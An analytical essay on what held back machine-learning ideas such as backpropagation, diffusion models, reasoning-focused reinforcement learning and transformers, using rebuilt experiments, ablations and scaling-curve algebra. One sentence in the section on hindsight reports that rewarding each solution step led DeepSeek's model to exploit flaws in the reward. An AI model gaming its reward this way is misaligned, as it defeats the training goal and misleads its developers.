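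In lectures in the mid-2010s, Hinton gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people before 2012. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers had set the starting weights badly, and they had used the wrong activation function. The factors for data and computers are larger than the ones he had given his students earlier, but the one for computers agrees with the table above, where AlexNet's two cards do about a million times the work of a 1-MIPS machine. Norvig's list is similar, with computing power first, followed by data and some small improvements in method. Both men rank resources highest, but their lists also include ideas that a bigger budget would not have supplied.

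### Landmark results on a handful of GPUs

Sutskever, who has worked on many of the field's best-known results since AlexNet, told Patel in November 2025 that important ideas have not needed much compute to prove. AlexNet used two GPUs. The transformer used between 8 and 64, and he estimated that 64 GPUs from 2017 would equal about two of today's. He said that OpenAI's o1, the model that established reinforcement learning on checkable answers, did not need especially large amounts of compute either. He has an interest in this claim because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has less money than its largest rivals and depends on the claim being true.

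But in the same conversation he said that "the bottleneck was compute" in the 1990s, when researchers had good ideas but could give only very small demonstrations of them, which convinced nobody. The two statements are consistent, because matching the arithmetic of two GPUs in 1998 would have required one of the largest computers in the world. The number of GPUs used shows whether an idea was practical to run in the year it succeeded, but not whether it had been practical ten years earlier.

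Patel also objected that the transformer had not become famous because of the first paper. Other researchers adopted it as it was shown to work at larger and larger scales, he said, and Sutskever agreed. For ideas whose advantage grows with scale, the original experiment is therefore only part of the testing required, and a laboratory with fifty candidates needs a way to choose which ones to test further.

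Karpathy's account of the period just before AlexNet is harder to reconcile with a shortage of compute. In a comment that Willison quotes, he recalls that in about 2011 algorithms seemed to be the main constraint, and that he was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger. Only GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, made it obvious that a bigger model would be better at a wide range of tasks. Gwern, who generally argues for the importance of compute, notes that around 2010 a researcher could do work at the front of the field on about $1,000 of hardware, and regards this as a criticism of the methods of the time, which could not have made use of a larger machine.

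Some researchers did have a use for more computing power. Cireşan's group had found one for a faster processor in 2010, and the AlexNet paper said in 2012 that its results would improve with faster GPUs and larger datasets. The value of a computer ten times more powerful in 2011 depended on whether its owner had a network that kept improving with size, and most researchers did not know such networks existed. In another interview, which Gwern quotes, Sutskever said that the ideas were all there, but the field lacked data, compute and, after those, the conviction that combining them would work. By 2011 the data and compute were cheap enough for a student project.

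## Finding which other advances an idea was waiting for

If researchers had the resources to run the decisive experiment and still did not get the result, the idea may have lacked another advance it needed. In machine learning we can check this directly, because an old experiment is mostly a program and a dataset that we can run again. We first rebuild the early version and confirm that it performs about as well as the original paper reported. Next we list what the adopted version has that the early one lacked, add each item to the early version by itself, and then add them all together. Finally, we remove one item at a time from the full version.

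Take two later advances, A and B. Let M₀ be the number of mistakes the old program makes, M_A and M_B the numbers with one advance added, and M_AB the number with both. The pair's benefit beyond the sum of the two separate benefits is

(M₀ − M_AB) − (M₀ − M_A) − (M₀ − M_B) = M_A + M_B − M₀ − M_AB

If this figure is large and positive, A and B are complements. If it is near zero, each would have shown its value without the other. If it is negative, their benefits partly overlap.

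We then check the result against the history in two ways. First, we estimate how long the winning combination would have taken to run on the machines of the time. If it needs a thousand times the arithmetic, the idea was also waiting for compute. Second, we find out when the last indispensable part appeared. If the field adopted the idea soon afterwards, the idea was probably waiting for that part. If all the parts had been available for ten years before then, neglect is the more likely explanation.

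### The 1989 digit reader, rebuilt

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy carried out much of this procedure on LeCun's 1989 zip-code reader. The original network had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, while Karpathy's version took about 90 seconds on a laptop.

His copy is close but not exact. The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank digits from the later MNIST collection and drew training and test sets of the same sizes as the originals. The 1989 paper also left out the pattern of connections between two layers, so he had to guess it. His copy made 82 mistakes on the 2,007 test digits, while the original made 102.

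Karpathy then added later techniques one after another, keeping the earlier changes each time. The original network was trained to output +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others, with squared error as the loss. He replaced this with cross-entropy loss, which turns the outputs into probabilities and penalises the network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. He then switched to AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight and also shrinks the weights slightly. Next, he shifted the training images by up to one pixel at random, so that the network rarely trained on exactly the same image twice. Finally, he added dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons during training (here a quarter of those in one layer), and replaced the old S-shaped activation function with ReLU.

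| Version | Passes through the data | Mistakes on 7,291 training digits | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 45 | 82 |
| + cross-entropy loss | 23 | 0 | 87 |
| + AdamW | 23 | 0 | 72 |
| + shifted images | 60 | 123 | 43 |
| + dropout and ReLU | 80 | 106 | 32 |

Together the changes removed about 60 per cent of the test errors. Training took almost four times as long, so it would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three on the 1989 workstation. LeCun's laboratory could have run the training for that long, so it lacked only the techniques for this gain.

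The order of the steps matters, though. Karpathy added cross-entropy first, and test mistakes rose from 82 to 87. He also tried ReLU by itself in the rebuilt network and saw no substantial gain. A researcher in 1989 who tested one change at a time, and kept only those that reduced test mistakes, could have discarded both.

The training column would have given that researcher a reason to hesitate. Cross-entropy eliminated all 45 training mistakes, which means the network had memorised its examples and its remaining mistakes were on digits it had not seen. Shifted images and dropout both make memorising harder. Someone who looked at both columns could have kept the new loss and looked for a remedy of that kind, but an automated system that recorded only the test score would have lacked this clue.

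Each figure comes from a single run. A count of 82 mistakes has a sampling error of about √82, or 9, and the difference between two such counts has an error of about 13 if we treat them as independent. The versions share the same test digits, which lowers the error, but each run's random starting weights raise it. The rise from 82 to 87 is therefore no evidence that cross-entropy did harm, and the fall from 87 to 72 isn't conclusive either. The drop from 72 to 43, and the overall drop from 82 to 32, are too large to be luck.

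The runs also don't establish which changes were necessary. Karpathy did not report results for the final network without cross-entropy, or for dropout without ReLU, so either cross-entropy or ReLU may have been unnecessary. Five changes make 32 combinations, which a laptop could run in an afternoon. Repeated runs of all 32 would show how much the result depends on each change. The exercise is easy enough for teaching. *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of notebooks from the research computing service Chameleon Cloud, has students rebuild the 1989 network and then try modern techniques on it.

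Karpathy also tried more data. The network made 82 mistakes with neither the extra data nor the new techniques, 54 when trained on 50,000 digits, 32 with the techniques alone, and 24 with both. Each change therefore helped without the other, though their gains overlapped: together they removed 58 mistakes, fewer than the 78 expected from adding their separate effects.

Karpathy's failures are at least as useful as his successes. He built a tiny vision transformer with roughly as many weights and as much arithmetic as the 1989 network, but could not get it to match the convolutional one. A vision transformer treats patches of an image as the items of a sequence. He also remarks that some later inventions, such as residual connections, help only in much larger networks. A rebuild at the original size will therefore miss any complement that works only at a larger size. Karpathy concluded that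 a visitor to 1989 would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. His experiment explains some of the digit reader's errors, but the field stayed sceptical for the next twenty years because of performance on larger images, which he did not test.

### Diffusion models and two changes that failed separately

Diffusion models provide a cleaner example, because the team that made them succeed also published what happened when it changed the main ingredients one at a time. The method starts by ruining pictures. Take an image x₀ and add a little random noise to it, a thousand times over:

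xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · (fresh noise)

Here βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise step t adds. The steps combine, so a program can jump straight to any stage:

xₜ = √Aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − Aₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise and Aₜ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. In the 2020 version β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, and by the last step √A is about 0.006, so practically nothing of the picture remains.

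A network then learns to undo one step at a time. When the steps are small enough, the reverse of each step is also a shift plus a little Gaussian noise, so the network only has to estimate the centre and perhaps the spread of that noise. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network a thousand times.

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, already had all of this, including the thousand steps. They judged their models mainly by log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model assigns to real images it has not seen. On handwritten digits they scored 317 bits, slightly below the 325 of adversarial networks, a rival method then a year old. They also set a record on artificial pictures of overlapping discs. These results were respectable but gave other researchers no strong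 reason to switch.

Five years later, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) kept the basic scheme but changed most of the rest. The table compares the two versions on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs.

| Part | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Amounts of noise | Learned | Fixed in advance |
| What the network estimates | Centre and spread of the reverse step | The noise ε, with the spread fixed |
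| Training objective | A bound on log-likelihood | Squared error in ε, weighted equally at every noise level |
| Network | Convolutions at several scales, plus a fully connected path | U-Net with 35.7 million weights, residual blocks and self-attention |
| Bound on log-likelihood (bits per colour value, lower is better) | 5.4 | 3.75 |

A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, passing detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. Self-attention is how a transformer links positions.

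The 2020 training procedure is short. The program picks an image, a random step t and some noise ε, mixes the image and noise using the formula above, and has the network predict the noise. The loss is the squared difference between ε and the prediction. The same prediction is used to take a reverse step, since subtracting a suitable fraction of it from xₜ gives the centre of the distribution for xₜ₋₁.

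Ho and colleagues then trained their new network with different combinations of output and objective. They scored the pictures by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as an image-recognition network registers them. Lower is better. Using roughly the 2015 choices, with the centre and spread both learned from the likelihood bound, the new network scored 23.69. Fixing the spread brought this down to 13.22. The remaining two changes give a complete set of four results:

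| | Likelihood bound | Equally weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Network estimates the centre | 13.22 | Training unstable |
| Network estimates the noise | 13.51 | 3.17 |

Used alone, estimating the noise gave slightly worse results, and the simpler objective made training fail. Together they cut the distance from 13 to 3 and beat nearly every published model. A laboratory that started from the older recipe and tried one change at a time would have rejected both. These are also single runs, but the drop is far too large to put down to chance.

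The algebra shows why the objective mattered so much. Written in terms of ε, the likelihood bound multiplies the squared error at step t by βₜ²/(2σₜ²(1 − βₜ)(1 − Aₜ)), where σₜ² is the variance of the reverse step. With the 2020 noise levels and σₜ² = βₜ, the weight at the second step is about fifty times the weight at step 500. The bound therefore trains the network mainly to remove noise that is almost invisible. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the bits their best model needed to encode an image exactly described details no viewer would notice. Dropping the weights shifted the emphasis of training to noisier images, where the network has to infer what the picture shows.

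One of the advances diffusion models needed was a better measure of image quality, such as FID, which was introduced in 2017 and gives better images lower scores. In 2015, people usually ranked models by likelihood. The diffusion model with the best images had an FID of 3.17, but its likelihood bound was slightly worse than that of the same network trained on the bound itself, at 3.75 bits per dimension against 3.70. A team that ranked its models by likelihood would have discarded it and kept the other version, whose FID was 13.51.

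Compute can be ruled out for the small images. *OBS-Diff* (2025), a paper on shrinking diffusion models, gives the cost of one forward pass through the 2020 CIFAR-10 network as 6.1 billion multiplications, each with an addition. Ho and colleagues trained for 800,000 steps on batches of 128 images, so the run took

3 × 2 × 6.1 × 10⁹ × 128 × 800,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is eight times AlexNet's total and about half that of the larger transformer of 2017. Assuming a good 2015 graphics card sustained 2 × 10¹² operations a second, one card would have needed 22 days. Even eight of the older cards that trained AlexNet could have finished in under two weeks, with the batch split between them to fit in memory. Ten runs, enough for comparisons like those in the table, would have taken eight 2015 cards about four weeks. Training on the larger 256 × 256 bedroom scenes took Ho and colleagues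 12.6 days on hardware that finished CIFAR-10 in 10.6 hours. At that ratio, a single run would have taken eight 2015 cards eleven weeks.

So the field was mostly waiting for ideas, but it is harder to say which idea came last. The U-Net appeared in 2015, the transformer's form of self-attention in 2017, and group normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the 2020 network at a steady size, in 2018. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon trained a network to remove noise at many levels with an objective close to the one Ho and colleagues adopted, and success followed within about a year. That timing is consistent with the objective being the missing idea. But the mathematics linking noise removal to this kind of model had been in print since 2011, and the new objective is simpler than the one it replaced. Song and Ermon's model scored 25.32 with a different network and method of generating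 images, so a similar objective was not sufficient. Neither the 2015 paper nor the 2020 one tests the new output and objective on the 2015 network. If that combination produced good pictures, much of the five-year delay would count as neglect.

### Reinforcement learning and the strength of the base model

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needed a good enough base model. Training starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text, and the quality of that model determines whether the method works.

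The procedure in DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes the reason easy to see. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each one a reward r, mainly for being correct. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

advantage = (r − average r of the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

If one answer in 16 is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing about solving the problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p gets at least one right answer in a group of 16 with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is 93 per cent when p is 15.6 per cent, 15 per cent when p is 1 per cent, and under 2 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent. A weak base model therefore uses nearly all its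 compute on groups from which it learns nothing.

DeepSeek's largest model initially scored 15.6 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, that reinforcement learning raised the score to 77.9 per cent. They conclude that the pretrained model already had the potential, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute brought it out.

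According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team's early attempts used a model with 7 billion weights and a mixture of experts with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The same approach produced large gains only when the researchers moved to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion weights, and they advise others to test it on sufficiently large models. A group with access only to the smaller models could reasonably have concluded in 2024 that the idea did not work.

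Size is only part of the explanation. In the same supplement, DeepSeek describes applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba with as many weights as the 7-billion model that failed. It reached 22.3 per cent on AIME, against 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1, and so could not have learned from o1's style of reasoning. Small models can also hold far more skill than they acquire through reinforcement learning alone. When DeepSeek trained a 7-billion Qwen model to imitate R1's written solutions, it reached 55.5 per cent.

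*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examined what a small model needs to start with for reinforcement learning to work well. The researchers gave two models of 3 billion weights, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.2, identical training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both scored poorly at first, but Qwen ended at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30. When the researchers read the models' answers, they noticed that Qwen already checked its results and backed out of dead ends before training, while Llama hardly ever did either.

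They then supplied the suspected missing part by briefly training Llama on worked examples that included backtracking and checking. With this training, Llama did as well as Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Examples with the same habits but wrong final answers worked equally well. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless filler left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, so the extra length did not explain the improvement. This is strong evidence for a complement, because the team held the method fixed, added one ingredient and controlled for the obvious alternative explanation, but the experiment covered only one arithmetic game and two small models.

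*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a different missing part, a first round of training on a few thousand written-out solutions. It states that without this round, reinforcement learning is unstable and produces degenerate text. DeepSeek's own results do not support this for mathematics. R1-Zero, which had no such round, reached 77.9 per cent, and its main faults were poor readability and a tendency to mix languages. An intermediate model that had the round scored only 59.0 per cent before further training raised its score.

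Training costs also help to classify the delay. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the training of R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The reinforcement learning that everyone now associates with the breakthrough therefore cost about a twentieth as much as the base model. But it depended on that model, which took far more compute and data to produce, so the cost of the reinforcement learning alone would wrongly suggest that the idea had been affordable for years. For most of the years after Liang's 2016 paper, I would attribute the delay to a lack of the compute and data needed to train a better base model.

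The last two or three years are less certain. Gandhi and colleagues note that earlier attempts on language models, from 2022 onwards, improved for a few rounds and then levelled off. The models may still have been too weak, or the recipes may have been wrong. Open models from 2022 and 2023 are still available, and running the 2025 recipe on each of them would show the first year it could have worked. The recipe does not seem to depend on borrowing from DeepSeek or OpenAI. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1, which it trained from scratch without other companies' model outputs, scored 97.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME. R1 had scored 75 per cent.

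### Several discoverers at once

Rebuilding takes effort, but publication dates alone sometimes suggest that the last advance an idea needed had only just been made. If several groups find the same idea independently within months, it probably had not been easy to find for decades beforehand.

We can roughly estimate how unlikely a long wait is by assuming that, once an idea becomes possible, independent groups find it at a constant average rate. The wait before the first discovery and the gap between the first and second then follow the same distribution, and the probability that the wait is more than k times the gap is 1 in k + 1. With a gap of two months, a wait of over twenty months would have a probability of 1 in 11, and a wait of 18 years less than 1 in 100.

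The variational autoencoder fits this pattern. One network turns an image into a mean m and a spread s for a few hidden variables, and another turns a random draw of those variables back into an image. Gradients cannot pass directly through a random draw, so the method writes the draw as z = m + s·ε and holds the noise ε fixed, which makes z change smoothly with m and s. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published the method in December 2013, Danilo Rezende and colleagues published essentially the same one in January 2014, and Karol Gregor and colleagues had released a related model in October 2013. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues trace the underlying idea of training a generating network and an interpreting network together to work by Hinton and others in 1995, and say it then went largely unexplored for nearly two decades.

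But the coincidence does not show what caused the discoveries to cluster. It could have been faster graphics cards, or software that computed gradients automatically. It could equally have been the attention that AlexNet had drawn to neural networks a year earlier, since a sudden increase in the number of people looking produces the same cluster of dates as a new tool. In that case, the rate of discovery was not constant, and the earlier lack of discoveries was due to neglect.

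Two designs for very deep networks published in 2015 may not have been independent discoveries. Schmidhuber's group published highway networks, which use learned gates to mix a layer's input with its output, in May. A team at Microsoft published residual networks in December. In a residual network, each layer computes y = x + F(x), adding its result to its input instead of replacing it, so the layer's slope is 1 + F′(x). In an ordinary network with a slope of 0.5 per layer, an error signal shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over fifty layers, and the added 1 prevents this. Schmidhuber regards residual networks as a special case of highway networks with the gates always open. Seven months was long enough for the Microsoft team to have read the earlier paper, so the two designs are weaker evidence than independent discoveries would be.

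It is also doubtful that residual connections were waiting for a missing tool. The LSTM had used much the same principle since 1997 to carry a signal across many time steps. Few people needed it for image networks until AlexNet had made deeper ones worth building, so the idea was probably waiting for the problem it solved, which arose shortly before 2015. Backpropagation shows that a cluster of rediscoveries does not prove an idea has only just become possible. It was rediscovered several times between 1982 and 1985, but Linnainmaa and Werbos had found it more than ten years before.

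### The rebuilder already knows the answer

Anyone who rebuilds an old experiment knows which later techniques succeeded, an advantage the original researchers lacked. Karpathy chose five techniques to improve a digit reader from the short list that had survived 33 years of competition, which nobody had in 1989. He kept cross-entropy even after it made the score worse because he knew it belonged in the final combination.

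Karpathy also relied on hindsight for smaller details. The formula for the starting weights was garbled in the scan of the 1989 paper, and he guessed that a square root had dropped out because one is standard in modern practice. He knew from experience which learning rate to use with AdamW. He also checked each change against the same 2,007 test digits, so the final count of 32 errors is probably a little too low.

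I think this objection rules out using the method to estimate how soon a faster searcher would have found the combination, but we can still use it to test whether an idea lacked a complement. That test doesn't depend on how we found the complement, and the four FID scores show that the two changes in diffusion models needed each other. For the search time, a rebuild gives only the best possible case, in which every guess is right the first time.

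A fairer test would give the searcher every technique published by a given date, including those that later came to nothing, without revealing which ones worked. We would then count the runs it needed to find a combination that worked. Such a test needs failed techniques, which papers seldom report, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes two. DeepSeek's researchers tried rewarding each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and they tried the tree search that had worked for the Go program AlphaGo. Both looked at least as promising as the method that succeeded. The first led the model to exploit flaws in the reward, and the second got stuck because text offers vastly more possible moves than a board game. The researchers add that these failures do not prove that either approach cannot work, and nobody yet knows whether they are bad ideas or ideas that still need another advance.

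## Testing ideas whose advantage appears only at large scale

An experiment can also fail because the model was too small. Some ideas help large models a great deal and small ones hardly at all, so a researcher on a modest budget can run a sound test, interpret it correctly and still drop an idea that would have helped a larger model. The shortage of computing power that delayed AlexNet was easier to recognise, because nobody in 1990 could have trained such a network and nobody thought they had tried. When an idea's advantage grows with scale, researchers can test it on a small model and get a negative result, which looks like evidence against the idea.

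An improvement is scale-dependent if its benefit changes with the amount of compute. To predict what will work on large models, researchers use small-scale proxies, which are inexpensive experiments on small models. How long a scale-dependent improvement stays hidden depends on how reliable these proxies are. Automated research would have far more ideas to test, so it would rely on proxies even more than people do.

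### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure an improvement by the compute it saves. If the old method needs 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10¹⁸, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. For a scale-dependent improvement, the gain is a function f(C) of the compute C given to the old method. The new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C) operations.

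For language models, loss tends to fall as a power of compute towards a floor E, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. Two methods then have the curves

L₁ − E = a₁·C^(−α₁)

L₂ − E = a₂·C^(−α₂)

To find f, set the new method's loss at C/f equal to the old method's loss at C:

a₂·(C/f)^(−α₂) = a₁·C^(−α₁)

Dividing by a₂ and raising both sides to the power −1/α₂ gives C/f = (a₁/a₂)^(−1/α₂)·C^(α₁/α₂), and so

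f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂)·C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If α₂ is larger, the gain grows with compute. If α₂ is smaller, the gain shrinks, and above some amount of compute the new method is worse.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted such curves to LSTMs and transformers, taking E as 1.9. In the revised version of the paper, the LSTM has a₁ = 39.7 and α₁ = 0.067, and a modern transformer has a₂ = 86.2 and α₂ = 0.093. The formula becomes

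f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093)·C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024·C^0.2796

At 10¹⁸ operations this is about 26, which matches the curves. The LSTM needs 10¹⁸ operations to get to 2.47 above the floor, and the transformer needs 3.9 × 10¹⁶.

| Compute given to the LSTM | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 94 |
| 10²² | 340 |

Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. If the curves are extended to less compute, the gain falls to 1 at about 10¹³ operations, roughly four months' work for a personal computer of 1990, and below that the LSTM would be ahead. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves only from 10¹⁶ operations upwards, so this extrapolation is an illustration of the algebra, not a finding about 1990.

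Luckily, the transformer already had an advantage at the scale where people first tested it. Another method's gain might grow at the same rate but start at 0.8 at 10¹⁶ operations, a run of about three hours on AlexNet's two graphics cards. At that scale, the new method would need a quarter more compute than the old one, and most laboratories would stop testing it, even though it would need 38 times less compute than the old one at 10²² operations.

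### LSTMs and transformers at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues got their curves by training LSTMs and transformers of many widths on the same collection of web text. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. For each kind of network, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths and used the results to set the rate for every size. They also built a "retro" transformer, which undid four changes made since 2017, to test whether those changes altered the slope of the curve.

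At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At 2.5 the ratio was 29, and an extrapolation to the compute of leading models in 2017 gave about 77. The formula above gives slightly lower ratios because the published exponents are rounded. The retro transformer had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089 against 0.093. Most of the change in slope therefore came with the transformer itself, and the later refinements mainly shifted the curve.

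Even the ratio of 29 seems to depend partly on extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach a loss of 2.5 above the floor. The largest LSTM in the study had 20.5 million weights and was trained on 40 tokens per weight. At six operations per weight per token, its training took only about 10¹⁷ operations.

The extrapolation matters more for the paper's historical claim. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given language-model loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360 at 2023 levels of compute. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers contributed a factor of 352, a corrected rule for sizing models a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted a factor of 2.6. On this account, most of the progress came from two ideas that became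 more valuable as compute budgets grew, although it had looked like the result of a steady supply of new ideas.

Epoch AI objects that the original version of the study extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and that the relationship between gains and scale might change over that range. The revised paper's sensitivity test shows how much this could matter. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total for 2023 ranges from 485 to 35,860.

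A poorly tuned baseline can also distort the comparison. The established recipe for LSTMs includes dropout, but Gundlach and colleagues found that one of their LSTMs reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. On the fitted LSTM curve, lowering the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 would take about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the transformer's whole measured advantage at the smaller scale. A researcher who had kept dropout would therefore have greatly overestimated the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that there is little published work on scaling LSTMs and that better settings might reduce the measured advantage further.

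Their accounting also shows that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose that mixture of experts makes transformers more efficient by a constant factor of 2, and that a series of ever larger transformers all use it. Compared with an LSTM, the series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient every year, while its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. The yearly gain comes from the increase in scale and not from any new invention, so a forecaster would be wrong to treat it as a rate of discovery that automated researchers will multiply.

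Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's earlier figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if compute had not grown. The measured gain between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold. If every run had been held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

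### Separate gains that do not multiply

If a new activation function reduces compute by a factor of 1.2 and a new optimiser reduces it by 1.7, using both may not reduce it by a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 3.6 million weights by undoing one modern feature at a time and measuring how much extra compute the model then needed. Moving the normalisation step from after each block to before it reduced compute by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser reduced it by 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent with momentum, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by 1.44. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

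Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from LSTM to early transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times. The measured total, from the same comparison at the same loss as before, was 7.9 times. For the four changes made since 2017, multiplication predicts 3.55 times, while the fitted curves give 1.33 times and individual training runs give 2.7 times. Both measurements fall below the prediction, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

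A likely reason is that the researchers removed each part from a design already tuned to include it. Removing a part then hurts more than adding it originally helped. In the diffusion experiments, testing changes one at a time had the opposite effect, hiding most of their benefit. An automated system can detect both errors by training the combined model, which takes little compute at this size.

### The sizing rule that went wrong at scale

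The corrected rule for sizing models is a purer example of a hidden advantage than the transformer is. Anyone training a language model must divide the compute between a bigger network and more text. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations, so for a fixed compute budget, a larger N means a smaller D.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, fitted curves to results from many small models and concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making models larger. They estimated that model size should grow as C^0.73 and training data as C^0.27, where C is compute. With 100 times more compute, the model would be 29 times larger but train on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, so each would increase about tenfold for the same increase in compute.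 They demonstrated this with their model Chinchilla.

Gundlach and colleagues worked out the compute-equivalent gain from switching rules. They took the loss formula of the Chinchilla paper as true,

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

and compared the loss from each division of the budget. The result has no constant exponent. At 10¹⁹ operations, slightly more than the main 2017 transformer took to train, the gain is 1.0, because the two rules happen to give equally good models. It is 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. A laboratory that tested the new rule only at 10¹⁹ would have found no benefit whatever. These figures assume that developers followed each rule exactly, and for many models nobody outside the company knows.

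*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this as the one large mistake people made in configuring transformers, since they tuned the other settings reasonably well all along. Kaplan and colleagues made the mistake by measuring a trend across model sizes and extrapolating it, which is the method that advocates of small-scale proxies recommend. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models, to leaving out the weights that represent the vocabulary, and to warming up the learning rate over the same number of steps in every run.

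Two of those three faults were unrelated to a lack of compute, and more careful small experiments could have exposed them. Checking whether a conclusion holds when weights are counted differently is tedious, but automated researchers could run hundreds of such checks. Part of the two-year delay therefore counts as neglect, even though the benefit appeared only in large models.

### Whether large gains need large experiments

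Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering scale-dependent ideas as well as from benefiting from them. Some algorithms might even hurt small models and help large ones. This is mathematically possible, but their main example is less worrying because the gain, though it grew with scale, was already obvious in a small test. The transformer was about seven times more efficient at 10¹⁶ operations, and the final experiments, which revealed the difference in slope, took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip released in 2017.

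Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago divided improvements to language models into those that help small models and those that help only large ones. They tested several on a version of GPT-2 reduced to 165 million weights, where three improvements of the first kind together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. From the literature, they estimated that the transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models, and they attribute perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain to improvements of the second kind. Their co-author Josephson, who describes the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), infers that the most valuable ideas took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

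The experiments don't support that inference. The team tested only one method from the second class, multi-query attention, which gave a gain of 1, meaning no saving. But multi-query attention is meant to reduce the memory a transformer uses while it writes text, not the training loss. A transformer normally stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each of its attention heads. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one key and one value per token. With 32 heads, this shrinks the store to a thirty-second of its size, which matters a great deal when a company serves long conversations to many users. Anyone can calculate that saving on paper for a model of any size, so an experiment has to show only that sharing does little harm to quality.

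The transformer didn't need a large experiment to show its advantage either. The larger model in the 2017 paper set records with less than a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶-operation run, though later refinements in the versions used today may have needed bigger experiments. About half of the ideas in Barnett's catalogue also needed less compute than GPT-2.

Mixture of experts is a better candidate for an idea whose benefit small tests understate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two later papers in which the gain rises with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² operations, and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. If the gain rises with compute, these estimates can't both be right for the same design, because the larger gain is at the smaller budget. Still, both papers agree that the gain rises, which suggests that the idea's long delay was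 partly because models were not yet big enough to need it.

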